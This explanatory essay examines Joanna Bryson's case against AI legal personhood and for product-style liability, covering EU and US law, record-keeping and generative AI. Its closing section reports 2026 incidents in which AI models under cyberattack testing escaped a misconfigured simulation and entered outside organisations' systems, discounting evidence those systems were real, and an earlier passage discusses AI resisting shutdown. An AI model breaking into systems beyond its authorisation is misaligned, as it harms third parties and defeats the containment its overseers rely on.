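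Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank has found further problems with relying on funds, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business among many of them, each with little money, which makes a minimum fund for each entity ineffective. Many entities may also run on the same underlying model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them at once. That is a problem for insurers, who rely on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time.

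The second problem would strain insurance whether or not the robots were persons. Zucca says it makes the incentives of the model's developer decisive, yet under current liability rules the developer bears only a small part of the harm the model's defects cause. That is a reason to pursue the developer, as Bryson would, and electronic personhood would not help with that.

### A smaller kind of personhood

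Another reply accepts that legal personality is divisible and builds on that point. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart and reassemble to solve particular problems. For example, a legislature could let an AI purchasing system make contracts in its own name while its owner remained liable for all its debts.

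In their 2017 paper, Bryson and her co-authors say that lawmakers should consider each right and duty separately, which gives her little reason to reject outright a law that let a robot make contracts but left its owner fully liable. Such a law would avoid the moral hazard, though it might be unnecessary because the owner could be the party to the contract instead. Her case is strongest against moving liability away from people, and she needs other arguments against the other rights and duties that personhood could include.

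### From Brussels to Idaho

In April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics sent the European Commission an open letter against electronic personhood. They said the proposal overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that giving robots the status of natural persons would give them human rights, and that the legal models of the company and the trust both assume a human behind the arrangement. Bryson makes a similar point about corporations.

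Parliament then abandoned the idea. In a resolution on civil liability in October 2020, members said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality, because the harm these systems do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Members instead wanted strict liability and compulsory insurance for the operators of high-risk systems. Bryson has pointed out on Philosophy Talk that UNESCO's principles on AI ethics, which 193 countries accepted, reject legal personality for AI.

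Some American states went further and banned legal personhood for AI, though not always for Bryson's reasons. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces the first ban, which Idaho passed in 2022, to Representative Tammy Nichols. She warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The law denies personhood to AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. Utah passed a similar law in 2024. Its sponsor, Walt Brooks, said it identified personhood as "a human being, and that's it", although companies in Utah are still legal persons.

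Liebman, who runs an animal-law programme, thinks this inconsistency shows that the legislators were making a political statement about who matters. It also leaves a practical gap, because a legislature can deny personhood to an AI system and still let it run a company, which is a legal person. Liebman cites Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of companies that operate through AI.

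A Kentucky proposal comes closer to Bryson's concern about blame. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that state representative Adrielle Camuel wants the law to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability.

### Companies run by machines

Corporate personhood is now the more urgent issue. Brakel (2026) reports in *Should AIs be people too?* that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June 2026. Delaware, where many American companies register, is exploring a kind of company that an AI agent would run alone. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, count at least four US states that prohibit AI personhood, but think the Delaware plan would give an AI corporate rights in practice.

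Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They argue that an entity needs a unified and lasting consciousness to deserve the rights of a natural person, and that current AI systems are probably not conscious and certainly not in that way. They also oppose corporate status for AI because they expect it to lead to more rights. People sympathise with a chatbot more easily than with a company, and the chatbot can argue for its own rights. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, a summary of the paper, Hoel (2026) adds that an AI running a company would inherit the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections.

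Strictly speaking, that is wrong, because a company's rights belong to the company, not to its chief executive. But if no human can overrule the AI, it would decide how to use those rights, so the practical effect would be much the same. Bryson's own condition for corporate personality would also be unmet, since no human with real control would suffer when the company broke the law. The slippery slope is more speculative, since companies have had legal personality for centuries and have gained many rights from it, but still can't vote.

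Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon are less worried about corporate AI persons. In October, before *The Rights Monster* appeared, their *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) answered Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and others who fear that rights for AI would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. They see no difficulty where the AI is a corporate person, because the state can dissolve any corporation it creates.

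They devote most of their paper to a harder case, a future AI that the law recognises as a natural person with a right to go on existing. They argue that American law would still permit a compulsory off-switch that suspended the system and saved its state, much as it permits quarantine or detention before trial, but that permanent deletion would be harder to justify. They also suggest that an AI with rights might cooperate with a shutdown it would resist if it had none.

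This is a good reply to people who worry about losing control, but it does not address Bryson's worry about who pays. If a court dissolved Northgate's electronic person the morning after the fire, the neighbours would still be €3.95 million short, and Northgate would still have saved the price of the sensors.

Alexander and Simon call a ban on building AI systems that would deserve rights a possible Plan A, and offer their own proposal as Plan B. They do not recommend rights for current systems or advise anyone to build systems that would deserve them. Bryson's advice not to build anything to which we would owe duties is a version of Plan A. So is the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which many political and civil organisations endorsed in 2026. *Artificial Persons* (2026) quotes its demand that nobody design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood". The paper also argues that future systems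 probably will have the moral capacities that personhood requires, including the ability to form and revise an idea of a good life. If someone builds such a system anyway, it may make a poor defendant, but that will not settle what the law should do to protect it.

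## How does she want AI regulated?

Bryson wants countries to regulate AI much as they already regulate cars and kettles, rather than make robots legal persons. AI is a manufactured product, and whoever makes or operates it should answer for what it does unless they can show that they took proper care. She thinks existing law can do most of this, but that countries lack the political will to apply it to software.

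### Rules for the people who make robots

Bryson helped to write an early version in September 2010, when two British research councils brought engineers, lawyers, artists and social scientists together to discuss robots. The group put five principles online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, contrast them with the novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws, which tell robots how to behave. Real rules have to tell people how to behave, they argue, so they addressed theirs to those who design, sell and use robots:

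1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should design them to be safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts, and nobody should use an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users.
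5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group gave the most thought to practical details under the last rule. Britain registers who is responsible for each car but not for each cat, and the group preferred to treat robots like cars. Each robot might come with a searchable online licence naming its manufacturer and the person who acquired it. A victim would then know whom to approach first, though the register would not settle who was liable, since a designer and a user might share the fault.

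These principles never had the force of law. In *Human Experience and AI Regulation*, Bryson (2024) writes that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adapted the second one for its own AI principles in 2019. She concedes that recommendations of this kind "have not proved adequate".

Calling a robot a product also leaves the problem of how to test its safety. Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, pointed out that safety depends on the task, and that a robot's exact task within a larger system may be hard to identify. A chatbot that one customer uses for recipes and another for medical advice is much harder for an inspector to test than a kettle, whose purpose is well known.

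### What the maker has to write down

A court also needs to know what the person named in a register did. In her 2019 chapter for lawyers, Bryson says that developers can easily document their design decisions, such as which learning algorithm and training data to use, when the system is ready for release, and whether to keep testing it if it continues to learn. Inspectors could check the documents before licensing a product, after a complaint or on a routine visit. She suggests that the law treat a failure to provide for accountability as negligence, and needless obscurity as deliberate evasion.

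*How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (Bryson and Theodorou, 2019) describes the records that AI developers should keep. Software teams already use revision-control systems that store the author and time of every change. These only help if each developer has a separate login and gives reasons for changes, and if the team also records which versions of borrowed software and training data it used. Once running, the product should log its inputs and actions. A company that cannot show it took proper care should be liable for whatever the product does.

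Bryson and Theodorou take the car industry as their model. After every fatal crash of a driverless car up to 2019, they write, newspapers could report within a week what the car had perceived, how it had classified it and what it was doing at the time. Car makers keep such records because regulators insist on accountability. Apple already checks the apps that outside programmers submit for the iPhone, and makes plenty of money, which Bryson and Theodorou offer as a reply to anyone who thinks it impossible to check the work of every programmer in the world.

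Bryson also wants developers to build AI in separate modules and restrict what each one can learn or control. A car's route-finder, for example, has no access to the brakes. This is ordinary engineering practice, and it makes faults easier to locate.

Bryson's group has some evidence that showing people a robot's workings helps them understand it. At Bath, the group built a display that lights up each part of a robot's plan as the robot uses it. People who saw the display understood the robot better, although they also rated it as more intelligent. In a 2024 pilot study, which Bryson summarised in her Cyprus slides, transparency again improved understanding, and people thought the robot less autonomous and more under human control. But the Bath display relied on a readable plan that people had written for the robot, and a large neural network has no such plan.

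Records are also useless to a victim who can't get them. Bryson's 2024 article cites the British Post Office scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because its accounting software, Horizon, showed money missing. The software had bugs, and staff at its supplier could alter branch accounts remotely, though the Post Office denied for years that anyone could. Some of the accused went to prison, and some killed themselves. Horizon was not a learning system, and engineers could have explained its faults, but the organisation bringing the charges also controlled the evidence. Secured logs would therefore need protection from the company that keeps them as well as from hackers.

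### From the log to the liable person

Suppose a hospital in Utrecht buys software to rank patients waiting in its emergency department. One night the software puts a woman with sepsis near the bottom of the list, and she waits five hours and loses a leg.

The log shows that a nurse entered her temperature correctly, as 39.8. The software treated this as a Fahrenheit reading, rejected it as impossible and ranked her without it. According to the revision history, a developer had changed the check on units eleven days earlier. A manager had approved the new version, and nobody had tested it with Celsius readings. The maker can't show that it took proper care, so it has to pay.

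If the entries had shown that the nurse typed 36.8, or that a hospital manager changed the settings to shorten the queue, the hospital would be responsible. If the faulty check had come from a supplier, Bryson would still have the woman claim from the maker. Bryson told InfoQ that companies need contracts that let them pass the cost of damage back to their suppliers, as car makers do. The maker could then recover its money if the contract allowed it and the supplier was solvent.

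It is less obvious which human should be penalized. In 2019 Bryson wrote that the person who chooses to let a system operate autonomously must be the one fined or jailed. But she told InfoQ that some people put too much responsibility on programmers. A programmer who notices a danger may have a moral obligation to blow the whistle, she said, but liability ultimately belongs to the whole company. These statements are compatible if the company compensates the woman and any personal penalty falls on the manager who approved an untested release.

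Companies might be tempted to choose someone more junior. If a nurse has to confirm every ranking, the hospital could blame her for confirming this one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. Bryson gives a good answer in the abstract of her 2025 Hong Kong lecture, which says that responsibility must centre on "empowered human agency" (University of Hong Kong). A nurse who confirms two hundred rankings a shift, with no time to examine any of them, has no real power over the software and should not be held responsible for it.

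### When nobody made the mistake

Now suppose there was no mix-up over units. The software gave her a low score because it had learned from old hospital records, in which young women with similar symptoms were seldom seriously ill. Nobody wrote that rule or knew the software had learned it. This is the responsibility gap that worried the European Parliament in 2017.

Bryson denies that such a gap has to exist. The developers chose the records and decided that the software was ready, so they still designed it, even though they automated part of the design. She also thinks that members of a society assign responsibility to one another, so no discovery in biology or computer science could reveal a point where it has to stop. If nobody is responsible for the woman's injury, lawmakers have failed to assign the responsibility, and they can correct that.

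This argument is persuasive about financial liability, because a law can make a company pay whether or not anyone deserves blame. It is less persuasive about prison. If the maker had tested the software on thousands of patients, including many young women, and followed every accepted standard, it would be unfair to jail the manager for a failure nobody could have foreseen.

In that case, Bryson and Theodorou's test also seems to excuse the company, which would leave the woman to bear the loss. Bryson's comparison with cars suggests the opposite, since the maker of a defective car may have to pay even if it was careful. *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an article in Noema, criticizes American law for holding AI developers liable only when victims can prove that a well-established precaution would have prevented the harm. It proposes that AI companies simply pay for the harm they cause. Bryson's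 approach is better for victims than American law because she expects the company to prove that it was careful, but a careful company would still pay nothing. She could fix this by requiring companies to compensate victims regardless of fault and punishing only people who were careless.

Her test also depends on who decides what counts as careful. Bryson likes product law partly because each industry works out its own best practice with the authorities, so the law keeps up with the technology. A company that finds a safer method can publish it, and its competitors then have to improve. But a whole industry may be careless. In 1932 an American appeal court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios that would have warned them of it. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that an entire trade can be too slow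 to adopt a useful device. Bryson's system would need judges equally willing to find standard practice in AI inadequate.

### Models that nobody can read

Bryson rejects the claim, often made by companies, that regulation would rule out the best AI because nobody can explain how it works. She points out that auditors never examine the synapses of a company's employees. They look for evidence that people followed the right procedures, and she argues that AI auditors can do the same by asking what tests the company ran and how it knew the product was ready. In the abstract of Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *Belgian and Flemish Policy Makers' Guide to AI Regulation* (2022), Bryson calls it a myth that opacity is relevant to regulation.

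Investigators can also test an opaque system from outside by varying its inputs and comparing its outputs. They could give the hospital's software the same readings for a woman and a man of the same age. If it consistently ranked the woman lower, they would have evidence of a fault.

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, is less confident that existing methods are enough. In *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, he accepts that a court can order a company to reveal its secrets and that experts can explain a complicated system. But some systems are opaque by nature, and for those he thinks society may need new kinds of explanation, or may have to accept unexplained decisions or keep machines from making them.

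Bryson has the stronger argument in liability cases, because a court can decide that a product is dangerous without knowing exactly why. Her approach offers less to someone contesting a single decision. If a bank refuses a woman a loan, outside tests might show that its software treats women worse on average, but not whether it would have lent to her if she had been a man with a different job history. Bryson's advice that the law should favour the simplest AI that does the job would help her more, since a bank can explain a short list of rules.

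Long supply chains make the records harder to assemble. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that the scale of AI systems and their wide range of uses can make it harder to assign responsibility and legal liability. The hospital's software might use a general model from one company, which a second company has adapted with data from a third. Bryson's rule gives the patient one obvious defendant. The rule is harder on a small software firm, which is unlikely to persuade a giant supplier to accept by contract the cost of its model's mistakes.

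### What European law now does

Bryson made this argument at a conference of the European chatbot industry in March 2023, in a talk called *AI Is Our Product*. The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, which became law in 2024. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) urged lawmakers to take liability more seriously. The Act mainly sets conditions that companies must meet before they sell AI and does not give victims a right to compensation.

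In her 2024 article, Bryson calls the EU's AI Act "almost an afterthought". She published a preprint that January, during the last arguments over the Act's text. She sometimes suspects that the EU designed the Act to distract lobbyists from its laws on digital services and markets, though she offers no evidence for this. She credits the Act with banning some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and requiring AI to identify itself to users. Above all, she says, it makes clear that digital products are products, and it requires records for high-risk systems, such as those that affect people's education, health care or access to credit.

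The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, supports Bryson's case more strongly because it expressly treats software as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. Bryson cited the directive in her 2025 Copenhagen keynote for the principle that digital products are products.

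If the hospital in Utrecht bought its software after that date, the woman could claim from the maker without proving that anyone was careless. She would have to show that the software was defective and caused her injury, but a court could order the maker to disclose its records. The court would presume a defect if the maker refused, and could presume one if a defect was likely but the technology made it excessively difficult to prove. She could also sue the supplier of a defective component. These rules go further than Bryson and Theodorou's test, because even a careful company may have to pay. They also deal with part of what went wrong at the Post Office. They narrow the responsibility gap but don't close it, because in most countries the maker can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

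The directive doesn't help the woman whose bank refused her a loan, because it covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The borrower can still use laws against discrimination, and EU data-protection law gives her rights over fully automated decisions, but she won't have the help with evidence that the proposal offered.

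The AI Act should eventually produce some of that evidence. Makers of high-risk systems will have to build in automatic logging and document how they designed and tested them. Operators will have to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, which is close to what Bryson means by empowered human agency. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) reports that commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the plan to revise the Act.

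### Generative AI and the companies that supply it

Bryson's recent talks apply the product argument to generative AI. In her Cyprus slides, she explains that a language model predicts the likeliest output for a given context, and that developers add "guardrails" to suppress outputs they don't want. The model still predicts something when it has too little relevant data, so she regards false statements as a normal result of how the product works and rejects the word "hallucination" for them. If she is right, a company cannot treat them as freak accidents.

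In Hong Kong she concluded from this that people should use generative AI only where an approximation will do. A lawyer might use it to draft a letter but should find earlier cases with a conventional search system, which retrieves exact records. This rule is too strict where an exact program can check the result. For instance, a generative model can write a mathematical proof, and a proof checker can verify every step.

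She is also increasingly worried about dependence on suppliers, the subject of her Max Planck Law talk on 25 September 2026. Dependence matters for liability because a government will hesitate to penalise a supplier it can't do without. Bryson does not think any country can be fully independent. Her slides describe sovereignty as having enough mutual dependence that each side has something to lose.

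European experience partly supports her. In her 2024 article, she recalls that Microsoft and Google threatened to withdraw services from the EU over its data-protection law, then more or less complied because they wanted access to 450 million fairly wealthy people. A large market helps a government enforce its rules, but it does not guarantee that the government will keep them, as the proposed delay to the AI Act illustrates.

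Her 2026 chapter in a NATO series is about armed forces, where the supplier may be an ally. It grew out of a talk in May 2025 and compares how the US military and the EU govern AI. Bryson argues that human control is possible and that humans must write and protect the rules (Hertie School). Human control of a weapon is little comfort, though, if nobody can hold the person in charge to account. In a note on the chapter, Bryson says it discusses working with NATO's "electoral autocracies" fairly directly (Hertie School).

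### The agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that models under test had entered other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic (2026) describes four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its staff were testing how well Claude models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Nguyen (2026), in *Who May Command*, also attributes the first disclosed incidents to failures of configuration and containment.

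Anthropic judged that its models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that the systems around them were real. A company that tests whether a model can break into computers can foresee that it may break into any computer it can reach, so there is no responsibility gap, even though nobody at Anthropic had told the models to attack outsiders. On Bryson's view, this recklessness is a defect in Anthropic's product and the open connection is a defect in its test, so Anthropic is responsible for both. If a contractor had set up the test, Anthropic could try to recover the cost from the contractor. Anthropic was able to report what its models had disregarded and that it found no attempt at concealment, which suggests that it kept the kind of log Bryson asks for.

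The new Product Liability Directive would not help the organisations whose systems the models entered, because it compensates individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. Those organisations would have to rely on national negligence or computer misuse laws.

Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to examine general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026).

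According to the same article, some lawyers think the Act does not apply, because it exempts research. But its exemption for testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The companies could say that they meant to run a simulation, and the Commission could answer that the agents entered real systems. Under Bryson's rule, the companies would be responsible either way. A fine would give them a reason to contain the next test properly, but it would not compensate the organisations their agents hacked.
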